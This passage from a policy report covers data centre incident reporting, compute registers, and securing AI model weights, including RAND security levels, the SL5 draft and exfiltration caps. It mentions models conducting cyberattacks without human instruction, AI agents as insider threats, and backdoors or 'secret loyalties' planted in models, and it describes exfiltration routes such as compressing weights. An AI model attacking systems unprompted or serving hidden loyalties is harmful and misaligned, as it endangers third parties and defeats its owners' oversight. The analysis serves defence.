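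- **By 9 am on Tuesday**, it sends Ofcom its name, the service affected and brief details of the incident. It copies the notice to the NCSC at the same time.
- **By 9 am on Thursday**, it sends a full report on when the incident began, whether it is continuing, what happened and what the impact could be, including abroad. It needs to include only what it knows. If the intruder came in through another regulated company, such as an IT contractor, the report must identify that company.
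- **After the full report**, it works out which customers the incident has probably harmed, and tells them what happened and why it thinks they are affected. According to Business Quarter, it must also keep them informed as the incident develops.

Both deadlines run from when the operator first becomes aware of the incident, so a slow first notice does not extend the deadline for the second. An operator with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline even if an intruder went undetected for a year.

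This order is a problem for an AI developer renting space in the building, because the operator's legal duty to warn customers begins only after the full report, which may come three days after the discovery. Copying a 130-gigabyte model, the size of the LLaMA model that leaked in 2023, takes about 17 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The Bill does not stop the operator from warning its tenants sooner, but a developer that wants an earlier warning should have the lease require it.

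Customers also have to believe the warning. Business Quarter points out that a genuine notice may ask them to change passwords or check their accounts, as a fraudulent email would. Exclaimer, which sells email services, recommends agreeing on a trusted channel in advance. A co-location site with thirty business tenants can do this more easily than a cloud company with millions of users.

### What a facility has to declare

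Incident reports tell a government about a site only after something has gone wrong. To know which sites exist, it needs a register.

In Britain, the operator of a regulated data centre would have three months to give Ofcom its name, address, directors' names and contact details. Under the Bill as introduced, it would have seven days to report a change. The list does not include the site's electrical capacity, tenants or chips, although capacity determines whether the Bill covers the site. Ministers could add categories later, and Ofcom could demand more in an information notice.

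Australia's register collects more detail on who owns and controls a critical asset, and operators must report changes within 30 days. For environmental reasons, the EU requires data centres with an IT load of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. A government could not learn from any of these registers how many accelerators a site has or who uses them.

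### The American reports on large clusters

The United States came closest to collecting that information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports about large AI models and large computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

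The order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, in machines sharing one data centre and a fast network. An Nvidia H100, the leading accelerator at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The calculation is simple:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 accelerators

Each H100 draws about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server's power, so such a cluster needs an IT load of roughly 130 MW. The newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast, so about 44,000 would be enough, with a load of about 80 MW. The order did not specify how precise the operations had to be. These chips run twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, so half as many would reach the threshold.

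A limit on operations per second, unlike one in megawatts, covers smaller and smaller buildings as chips improve. By the earlier estimate, Colossus 2 has a little under 400,000 B200-class accelerators, which would put it at about nine times the order's threshold.

The order also required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total. A cluster just large enough to be reported, working at 40% of its theoretical speed, would take about 29 days to perform that many operations. The government would therefore have known which clusters could train such a model in about a month, as well as which companies were training one. Developers also had to report how they physically and digitally protected the training process and the model weights from theft.

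In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the department if it had reached a threshold or planned to do so within six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. Federal officials lost a planned source of regular, comparable information just as clusters began to exceed the threshold.

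### Malaysia's plan to count chips

Malaysia is planning something similar for a different reason. The United States suspects that companies use the country to get restricted accelerators to China. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies applying to build data centres would have to disclose who operates the centres, where they are, how much electricity they consume and how many GPUs the companies are bringing in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

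Later that month Johari narrowed the plan to GPUs subject to US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reported. A site with only Chinese-designed accelerators that fall outside those controls would have nothing to declare. The plan would help Malaysia show Washington where American chips are, but it would not show the Malaysian government all the AI computing in the country.

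No such disclosure law was in force at the end of November. The Digital Ministry, which is drafting legislation on data centres, expected to put a bill to parliament in 2027 if the government approved it.

Governments ask for both numbers so that they can compare them. If an operator has imported 5,000 accelerators but its site draws almost no power, the accelerators may have gone elsewhere. Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that electricity use is too rough a measure for counting chips. Accelerator models differ in their rated power, they seldom draw exactly that amount, and processors, storage and cooling use power as well. Operators may also install accelerators long after importing them.

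A rough calculation supports the objection. An IT load of 10 MW could power about 5,600 B200s or 7,800 H100s. If a company with 5,600 B200s secretly exported 500 of them, its electricity use would fall by about 9%, and an ordinary change in workload could hide that. The comparison would expose a nearly empty building but miss the loss of one chip in ten. Inspectors checking serial numbers against import records would be much more likely to notice the missing chips. Johari has not said whether the law would provide for inspections or require serial numbers.

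Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. The main aim is to free capacity for others, but the charge would also make it more expensive to keep a half-empty data centre as cover for smuggling.

Operators may not know who uses the chips, which is the question that most interests Washington. Johari said his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that Malaysia had never required this information before and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Co-location companies may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. Tan suggested starting with a secure and confidential way to report.

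### What operators get back

When the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, it promised a data infrastructure team of senior officials. The team would watch for threats, give operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and coordinate the emergency services during an incident. This was a policy commitment, so an operator cannot sue if the help is slow.

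The Bill would strengthen the flow of information from the state, but mostly by allowing authorities to share it rather than requiring them to. After receiving a report, Ofcom or the NCSC may give the operator information to help it deal with the incident. They may also warn other regulated companies if that is necessary to prevent similar incidents. The UK government expects the amount of support to vary with the circumstances. NIS2, by contrast, requires the national authority or response team to reply to an early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and to give advice if the company asks for it.

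The NCSC could also alert its counterparts abroad if an incident is likely to have a significant impact in their countries. According to Telecompaper, the government moved in October 2026 to restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Operators in those countries will probably welcome the limit, because it keeps descriptions of their weaknesses among allies. But it excludes Singapore and Malaysia, where many of the same companies run data centres.

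The voluntary Data Centre Covenant adds an information-sharing arrangement for sites that want its benefits.

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. According to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, the clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws so that participants don't duplicate or disrupt one another's work. It would also confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the fixes. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose whether to take part.

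The clearinghouse could be more useful to an operator than another reporting form. AI models can find flaws faster than companies can repair them, and the operator of a cooling system needs to know which few of several hundred reported flaws an attacker could use. But the order only instructed officials to create the clearinghouse, and Cooley's table of the order's deadlines lists none for it. Operators should not rely on the clearinghouse until they have seen it work.

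On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. They apply when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. A week earlier the White House's Super Intelligence Force had called on AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but there was no penalty for failing to do so.

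### Who reports on the AI itself?

In February 2026 a British MP tried to add AI risks to the factors that companies must consider when they report incidents. The minister replied that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give one source of risk undue priority, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The MP withdrew the amendment, but the government has since moved some way towards his position with its own October amendment on AI cyber incidents.

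The minister's position makes sense for ordinary attacks. If a hacker shuts down a data hall, Ofcom needs the same report whether a person or a model wrote the code. The harder case is an AI system that runs in the hall and attacks somebody else. Mondaq notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents showing that their models could conduct attacks without human instruction.

If a tenant's model broke into a British hospital's network from a co-location site, the Bill's reporting duty might apply even though the data centre itself was working perfectly, because the duty covers incidents with "any other impact" in the UK that is significant. But it applies only once the operator is aware of the incident, and a company that supplies power, cooling and physical security would probably hear about the attack from the hospital. The operator could find out sooner only by monitoring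 its tenants' computing, which few tenants would accept.

It makes more sense to get this information from the developer, as the EU's AI Act does. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using, or learning that it will use, more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model. It must also report serious incidents involving its most capable models. A cluster at the old American threshold could reach 10^25 operations in about three days, again at 40% of its theoretical speed.

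Even in the EU, the model's developer and the data centre operator report to different authorities under separate laws. NIS2 does not require the operator to disclose that its building houses a notified model, so the authority that inspects the site's physical security may not know that one hall needs special attention. Under the revoked American order, a single department would have received the cluster's location, the developer's security measures and the details of the model.

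### Confidentiality and liability

In an incident report, an operator hurriedly describes its own weaknesses to the body that can fine it. Operators worry that the details will leak to attackers or competitors, and that customers will use the report against them in court.

The British Bill as introduced requires Ofcom and the NCSC to leave out confidential information, and anything that could harm a regulated company's security or commercial interests, when they pass information to other companies or foreign authorities. A company that receives the information cannot pass it on without permission.

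The protection is weaker when the authorities decide to inform the public. They must consult the operator and withhold anything that could harm security, but this rule does not mention commercial interests. An operator could therefore lose customers over a public notice that it opposed. This seems right, since a company would otherwise cite commercial embarrassment as a reason for silence.

The laws differ widely in how they protect companies that report incidents. Under NIS2, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability. The American Act of 2022 exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests, bars lawsuits based solely on the submission of a report, and restricts regulators from punishing a company using information obtained only through its report. Since late 2024, if a company volunteers information about an incident to the Australian Signals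 Directorate, regulators generally cannot use that information to pursue the company for civil breaches.

The reporting clause in the British Bill contains no comparable promise. It does not stop Ofcom from investigating an operator based on the operator's own report, or a customer from suing after receiving the required notice. An operator's lawyers will want to check such a document carefully, and they have 24 hours to do so. The first notice can be very short, which helps.

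Voluntary schemes depend even more on legal protection, because a nervous company can stay out. Companies joining the American clearinghouse would need protection from private lawsuits, which requires a statute rather than an executive order. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave such protection for sharing information about threats. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it in November for only a few months. Few companies will design a long-term sharing arrangement that relies on protection that may soon lapse again.

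### What should the public know?

Residents near a planned data centre usually ask who will run it, how much electricity and water it will need and how it will affect their bills. In the United States, developers have often asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before answering these questions. Pennsylvania's ban on such agreements is a reaction to that secrecy.

Developers have some legitimate reasons to keep details private. Early publicity can raise the price of land or help a competitor, and naming a tenant may attract attackers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified its strike on the Amazon site in Bahrain by pointing to the American military work there. A government that publishes a list of the buildings holding its most sensitive systems saves an enemy the work of identifying them.

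A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is impossible to hide. Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest sites from satellite images and public permits, and a foreign intelligence service can do at least as well. Keeping such a site's location and power demand from its neighbours therefore adds little security. The details worth protecting are less visible, and residents do not need them to object to a substation. They include which hall a particular tenant uses, how the network cables enter the building and who supplies the door controls.

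The EU's energy database collects figures from each data centre, keeps them confidential and publishes only totals. This confidentiality may protect a small site whose customers value discretion, but for a very large campus it mainly prevents nearby residents from learning how much water the site uses.

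## What would stop a foreign state from stealing or sabotaging the AI inside?

Most of the duties described so far aim to keep a data centre running. A site can meet all of them while somebody copies the model inside, because copying a file does not interrupt any service. Sabotage may not interrupt service either. Nevo (2025), in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness in an AI system, and saves it for a war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for one.

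Nothing in common use today would reliably stop a leading intelligence agency that made theft or sabotage of the AI a top priority. Several detailed designs for stopping one appeared in 2026, but most are drafts or proposals. Few laws require anyone to protect model weights.

### Why ordinary standards fall short

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with how a large training site works. The standards include ISO/IEC 27001, the main international one, and several from NIST, the American standards agency. They work well in the offices and ordinary data centres they were written for, but some of their assumptions don't hold in AI training.

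Most data in a training cluster moves between accelerators inside the site, which undermines the assumption that defenders can inspect traffic at the edge of the network. An Nvidia B200 can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second with neighbouring chips, counting both directions, so a terabyte of weights could pass from one chip to another in about a second. These internal networks have no natural inspection point, and ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume.

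Training also produces many copies of the model. Hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The system therefore regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can restart. A thief who can't reach the accelerators may be able to reach the storage that holds the checkpoints.

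Each server also contains a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. It works independently of the main operating system and can change the software that starts the machine. An intruder who gains control of it may therefore keep access even after the operating system is reinstalled. The controllers share a management network, so one break-in can spread across the cluster.

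Once defenders suspect a break-in, they must decide whether to shut the site down. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, a site with 50,000 of them loses $3.6 million of computing for each day it is shut down. A security team will need strong evidence before it asks for a shutdown, and a careful intruder leaves little evidence behind.

Sharing accelerators adds another risk. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system does not properly clear a chip's memory after one tenant's job, the next tenant may be able to read the data left behind. They also cite research in which attackers altered bits in a GPU's memory and made the AI model running on it much less accurate.

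Model weights are easier to protect than the ideas behind a model because the files are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much data or read it out over the telephone, and it is hard to send it out of a building unnoticed. RAND calls the ideas "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, and an employee can carry many of them in their head.

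### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND introduced its security levels in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It identified 38 ways of attacking an AI company, from password guessing to military takeover, and estimated which of them different kinds of attacker could use. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system should be able to withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
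|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

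The same intelligence agency can be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how badly it wants the model. A site might therefore become unsafe, without any change to the building, when one of its models turns out to matter in a war.

An ordinary company could reach SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls against 31 methods of attack, which a company could put in place step by step within six to 12 months. But SL3 is designed to stop criminals and disgruntled employees, so a company that meets it in full should still expect a determined state to get past its defences.

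Not all companies have aimed even that high. In 2025 Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for comparable models. Companies revise these plans often, so the comparison may be out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice at the leading AI companies falls short of SL5. It predicts that, without a change of course, AI systems will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

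### The SL5 Standard

The institute's SL5 Task Force is trying to change that. It brings together staff from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers with current and former government security specialists. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force aims to give AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that they could put it in place within six months of deciding to.

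The standard is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that American government agencies and their contractors use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds instructions for a particular setting. For example, one control requires an organisation to prevent information from leaking, without specifying how. The overlay adds that hardware must physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

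Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families, compared with RAND's 262 for SL3. The number is lower only because the draft is incomplete. It covers the measures that take longest to prepare, and a company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

The network has no connection to the internet. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so engineers can't run ad hoc experiments. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. Each enclave must fit within a single site, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Other parts of the network can span several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different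 manufacturers, so that a hidden flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

The draft's rules for the building draw on ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Windows are prohibited unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two locked doors that lets in only the person who has been checked. Shielding stops radio signals from leaving, because someone with a receiver nearby can sometimes reconstruct secrets such as encryption keys from the faint emissions of electronic equipment. The racks in the enclaves need their own shielding, which must reduce the power of signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

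Of the draft's requirements, those for accelerators are the furthest from what anyone can buy. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip must decrypt them to use them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the accelerator to block even its own server from accessing the decrypted weights in its memory, to refuse unsigned code and to resist physical tampering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how similar hardware could protect both a customer's data and the model while the model answers questions. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, have some of these features. But their memory protection depends on the server's main processor, and the commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks.

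Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a private company can check it only against sources it may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these checks may not catch a recruit working for a foreign intelligence service, and that companies may need the government's help.

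The supply-chain controls cover data as well as equipment. Companies should test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, inspect critical parts for tampering and keep an inventory of suppliers. They must also hold training data from outside in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed suspicious cases, because an attacker can hide material in the data that gives the finished model a backdoor. This screening is one of the weakest parts of the design, because nobody yet knows how to reliably detect such material when a skilled attacker has prepared it.

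Another weakness is that the company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the secure areas. The draft lists this as an open question. A manager under pressure to open a site on time might certify it before it is ready.

### Why start with the walls and the chips?

The task force began with items that a company must plan years ahead. Chip development takes years, and designers need to know about a security feature before they finalise the silicon. Shielding and unbroken walls should be included in a building's first drawings. Recruiting and vetting enough people to guard a site around the clock also takes time.

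If a company discovered in 2028 that its newest model needed SL5, it could change its passwords in a day and its software within months, but replacing 50,000 accelerators or stripping a working hall back to the concrete would stop the work it wanted to protect. IAPS also argues that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper. Many of the largest sites are under construction now.

### How long does a terabyte take to leave?

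The limit on outgoing data is the measure that makes the most use of the size of the weights. Suppose that a model takes up 1 terabyte and that its only way out is a link limited to 1 megabit per second:

1 terabyte = 10^12 bytes = 8 × 10^12 bits

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days

At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for office networks, the same theft takes a little over two hours. The SL5 draft does not set a figure, so a company would choose one to suit the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

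The cap works even if nobody notices the intruder at first, provided that somebody notices within 93 days. A patient thief would use only part of the link to avoid attention, and at a tenth of its capacity the theft would take about two and a half years. The hackers whom American officials found in energy and water networks in 2024 had been there longer than that, for at least five years.

Thieves can also shrink the file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding it to four usually leaves a model that works, though somewhat less well. That would cut the 93 days to 23. An attacker could do this inside the enclave only after defeating several other protections, but a company should still allow for it when setting the cap.

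The limit also restricts legitimate users. A token, the unit in which language models write, is about four characters of English, or 32 bits. The link could therefore carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for around 1,000 people receiving 30 tokens per second each. That would be enough for a research team but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers.

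The cap also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, since the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. Under the SL5 draft, staff would have to carry these updates between enclaves on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues call this speculative and concede that such training may be infeasible.

Even a perfect cap on outgoing data leaves several routes open. It doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a drive, which is why the draft also has mantraps and the two-person rule. Algorithmic insights are small enough to get out under the cap, since a megabyte of notes would take only eight seconds to send. A rival can also put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a cheaper imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation. The cap doesn't prevent sabotage either, because a saboteur needs to get something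 into the data centre.

AI companies have begun to use the idea. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. It did not publish the figures, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for its models.

### Protecting the finished model against tampering

*AI Integrity* (2026), one of the few proposals that concentrate on sabotage, recommends voluntary NIST standards against backdoors and "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly serves someone other than its owner. The standards would have three levels based on RAND's scale. The second would defend against SL4 attackers, a category that includes many foreign intelligence agencies. Developers would record where their training data came from, keep a fingerprint of each version of a model and require several people to authorise changes.

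A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole model file, and it changes if even one weight changes. The company could therefore use it to detect tampering with a finished model, but not a backdoor that entered through the training data, because the model would already be compromised when the company took the fingerprint.

RAND has gone further in designing a building for finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published on 4 August, describes sites for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions. The sites aim for SL5 and combine three techniques:

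- **Partitioning** divides the system into separate parts, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the others.
- **Data diodes** are links that physically carry data in one direction only. In a typical optical version, one end has a transmitter and no receiver, so no software error can make data flow backwards.
- **Formal methods** are mathematical proofs that a component does what its specification allows and nothing else. They are practical only for simple components, so the design strips out every feature it can.

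A diode alone does not stop weights from being stolen, because the model's answers have to leave and the weights might leave the same way. The design therefore also relies on formally verified rules for what may pass between its parts.

The site would be inconvenient to use because it would have limited connections, software that rarely changes and few people allowed inside. A company that improves its chatbot every week would find it close to useless. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users may accept an older model in return for confidence that nobody has copied or tampered with it.

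RAND argues that proven technology is enough to build such sites today. No one claims as much for SL5 training, which still needs chips that are not on sale. If a spy copies the weights at the site where the developer trains the model, moving the original to a more secure site afterwards protects only against tampering.

### NIST's draft and what it leaves out

The US government's own work is less advanced. NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft of SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026, with comments open until 25 September. At the end of November there was no sign of a final version. The draft responds to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

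The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs models, and the storage zone holds the data and the weights. Users and outside data come in through the access zone, and administrators control the system from the management zone. The zones come from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, which resemble AI data centres but usually serve fewer users, whom their operators know better.

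Guo and Tomlinson identify more than a dozen kinds of threat and challenge. Besides those already mentioned, these include malicious software packages, poisoned models from public repositories, inputs designed to use up computing power, and interception of traffic between sites that train a model together. They also treat AI agents as possible insider threats, because an agent with access to a company's systems can misuse that access as an employee can.

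Shared data centres face what has been called a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to keep its weights safe, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either. One solution is to encrypt data and isolate it in hardware so that even the operator can't read it. This would let a developer rent space from a company it does not entirely trust, but the operator would know even less about what its tenants are doing.

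The draft's recommendations are sensible but general. It recommends that operators control and log every request at the gateway to a model, require each user and device to prove its identity continuously, and have a person approve critical actions such as releasing a model. It also recommends designing jobs to survive hardware failures and building in security from the start. It mentions limiting the rate at which data enters and leaves some high-security sites, but gives no figures. It does not specify which attackers a site that follows its advice could withstand.

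The draft also covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site's perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. These may be the easiest ways in for a foreign state. An operator that followed every recommendation in the draft could still be vulnerable if, for example, a state bribed one of its guards.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Tomlinson works, is also developing a broader framework. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on 22 and 23 July includes his talk on an AI data centre security standard framework, along with sessions on construction, staff, and power and cooling. At the workshop, RAND presented its SL3 controls, and the SL5 Task Force presented its overlay and a companion version of the ICD 705 rules. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and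 Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

A talk at the workshop suggests that NIST may build on the private drafts rather than start again. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends adding overlays to SP 800-53, and this approach would save time because the companies already know that catalogue. But the talk does not commit NIST to doing this, and NIST has not adopted either RAND's controls or the SL5 Standard.

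### Who has to do any of this?

The clearest legal duty is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cyber security for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the Commission. The duty applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, even if the data centre is in Texas.

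The duty took effect in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can also fine a developer for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to an information request. Its information requests could give a regulator its first detailed view of how the largest developers protect their weights.

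What counts as "adequate" is less clear. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lets developers show that they comply. Under the code, a developer states which attackers its security should stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which roughly matches SL3, plus any other attackers the developer expects. Whether a developer plans for a foreign intelligence agency therefore depends largely on its own assessment. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since few people would bother to steal it.

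Article 55 binds the developer, not the data centre operator. A developer that rents accelerators in someone else's building has to rely on its contracts for secure walls, guards and door controls. If the operator breaks the contract, the developer can sue it, but the Commission can pursue only the developer. A large developer can probably dictate security terms to a small neocloud, but a small developer renting from one of the biggest cloud companies will have to accept the terms it is offered.

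In June 2026, ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 033, a technical specification for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it calls for isolation between users of the same accelerator, a ban on remote logins to the most powerful administrator accounts, secure logs of AI activity, and support for resuming training after an attack. The specification is voluntary. Unlike a formally recognised "harmonised standard", it does not create a legal presumption that a developer who follows it complies with Article 55.

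Outside the EU, most of the rules are voluntary or indirect. General cyber security laws in Britain and elsewhere may require an operator to protect its site, but they do not set a standard for protecting the model weights stored there. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The law lets developers decide how strong that security should be.

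American federal guidance can still become compulsory through contracts and leases. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that SP 800-53 began as guidance and is now part of the terms for many government contractors. Once NIST finalises SP 800-239, agencies could write it into contracts too, and security terms in federal leases could bind operators on government land. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility, although most of its measures fall to the operator.

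### Is it worth the money and the delay?

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the American government lead their construction and own them, with private partners helping to run them, as they do the national laboratories. According to IAPS, the largest American data centre companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. On those figures, SL5 would be a large but not impossible added cost for the industry as a whole.

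Delay may be the stronger objection. Engineers who cannot run untested code, use the internet or train across several sites will work more slowly. A company that accepts these limits alone may fall behind its rivals, and a country that imposes them on all its companies may fall behind another country. Someone who thinks the United States needs to stay ahead of China in AI could reasonably conclude that SL5 would slow the country enough to lose the lead it was meant to protect.

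Nevo replies that companies and governments should develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, which he calls "optionality". Research on tamper-resistant chips or better staff vetting does not slow training runs, and the protection will be ready if a model turns out to matter for national security. He would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that proved more dangerous than expected.

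This answers the objection for research, but only partly for buildings. A shielded hall costs more even if the company never activates the rest of SL5, and the company has to decide whether to build one before it knows how capable its future models will be. The plan to activate SL5 within six months also works only if the company recognises a critical model early enough. A foreign state that already has access to the network would have plenty of time to copy the model in those six months.

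The task force intends SL5 mainly for a company's most capable internal models, especially those that could automate AI research, which reduces the cost somewhat. A developer could keep one such model in an enclave and serve customers a weaker one from ordinary sites. This becomes harder if competition pushes the developer to sell its best model as soon as training ends.

Some security specialists doubt that any of this would stop a top-priority operation by a major state. IAPS acknowledges that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, and Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such an attack. But security that falls short of SL5 can still force an attacker to spend more, take longer and risk discovery, and it can shut out the many states and criminal groups that don't have a billion dollars to spend on one theft.

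Companies are unlikely to pay for all of this themselves. The British government has argued that a data centre failure can harm the country far more than the company, and Nevo and IAPS both apply that argument to AI. They mainly want governments to fund research, share intelligence and set standards, while New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasises incentives for operators. Incentives would suit measures such as RAND's SL3 controls, which a company can adopt within a year and which also protect it from criminals. Incentives are less likely to persuade a company to cut its best researchers off from the internet.

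## What does it mean to ask a data centre to serve the national interest?

In 2026, Australia and the United Kingdom each published a list of what they want from data centres, and each offers faster treatment to projects that comply. The lists cover security along with energy, water, jobs and domestic technology, so a developer could do well on most items and still protect its models badly.

Australia's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* dates from 23 March 2026 and Britain's Data Centre Covenant from 28 October. Both work as conditions for companies that need a quick approval or a grid connection, though neither is a law.

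### Australia's five expectations

The Expectations come from the National AI Plan, the federal government's strategy for AI. They also respond to feedback from industry, utilities, unions, and the states and territories. The Australian Government addresses them to investors and developers as well as operators, so they apply even to a fund that pays for a site and never touches a server. It asks these companies to:

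1. put Australia's national interest first
2. support the energy transition
3. use water responsibly
4. invest in Australian skills and jobs
5. build up research, innovation and local capability.

The security content belongs to the first expectation. Companies should protect sensitive data, prepare for threats and limit access.

These aims are sensible, but they don't specify how much protection is enough or which attackers to protect against. A locked door with a sign-in sheet limits access, and so does a shielded hall that nobody may enter alone. One site might be ready for thieves who want to resell the hardware and another for a foreign intelligence agency, and both operators could claim to have prepared for threats.

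The Expectations do not change existing law, so what they add depends on the site. An operator covered by the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act must already manage the same kinds of risk. The Act usually does not cover sites that only train AI models, so there the government is asking for protection that the Act does not require. The request is worded in general terms, even though these are the sites where a thief is most likely to be a foreign state.

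### A faster place in the queue

Officials give priority in Commonwealth (federal) assessments to data centre proposals that align closely with the Australian Government's Expectations. Other proposals may wait longer, but they face the same legal tests. This mechanism is much weaker than the government suggests when it writes that the Expectations will make sure development "only happens when it aligns with Australia's interest".

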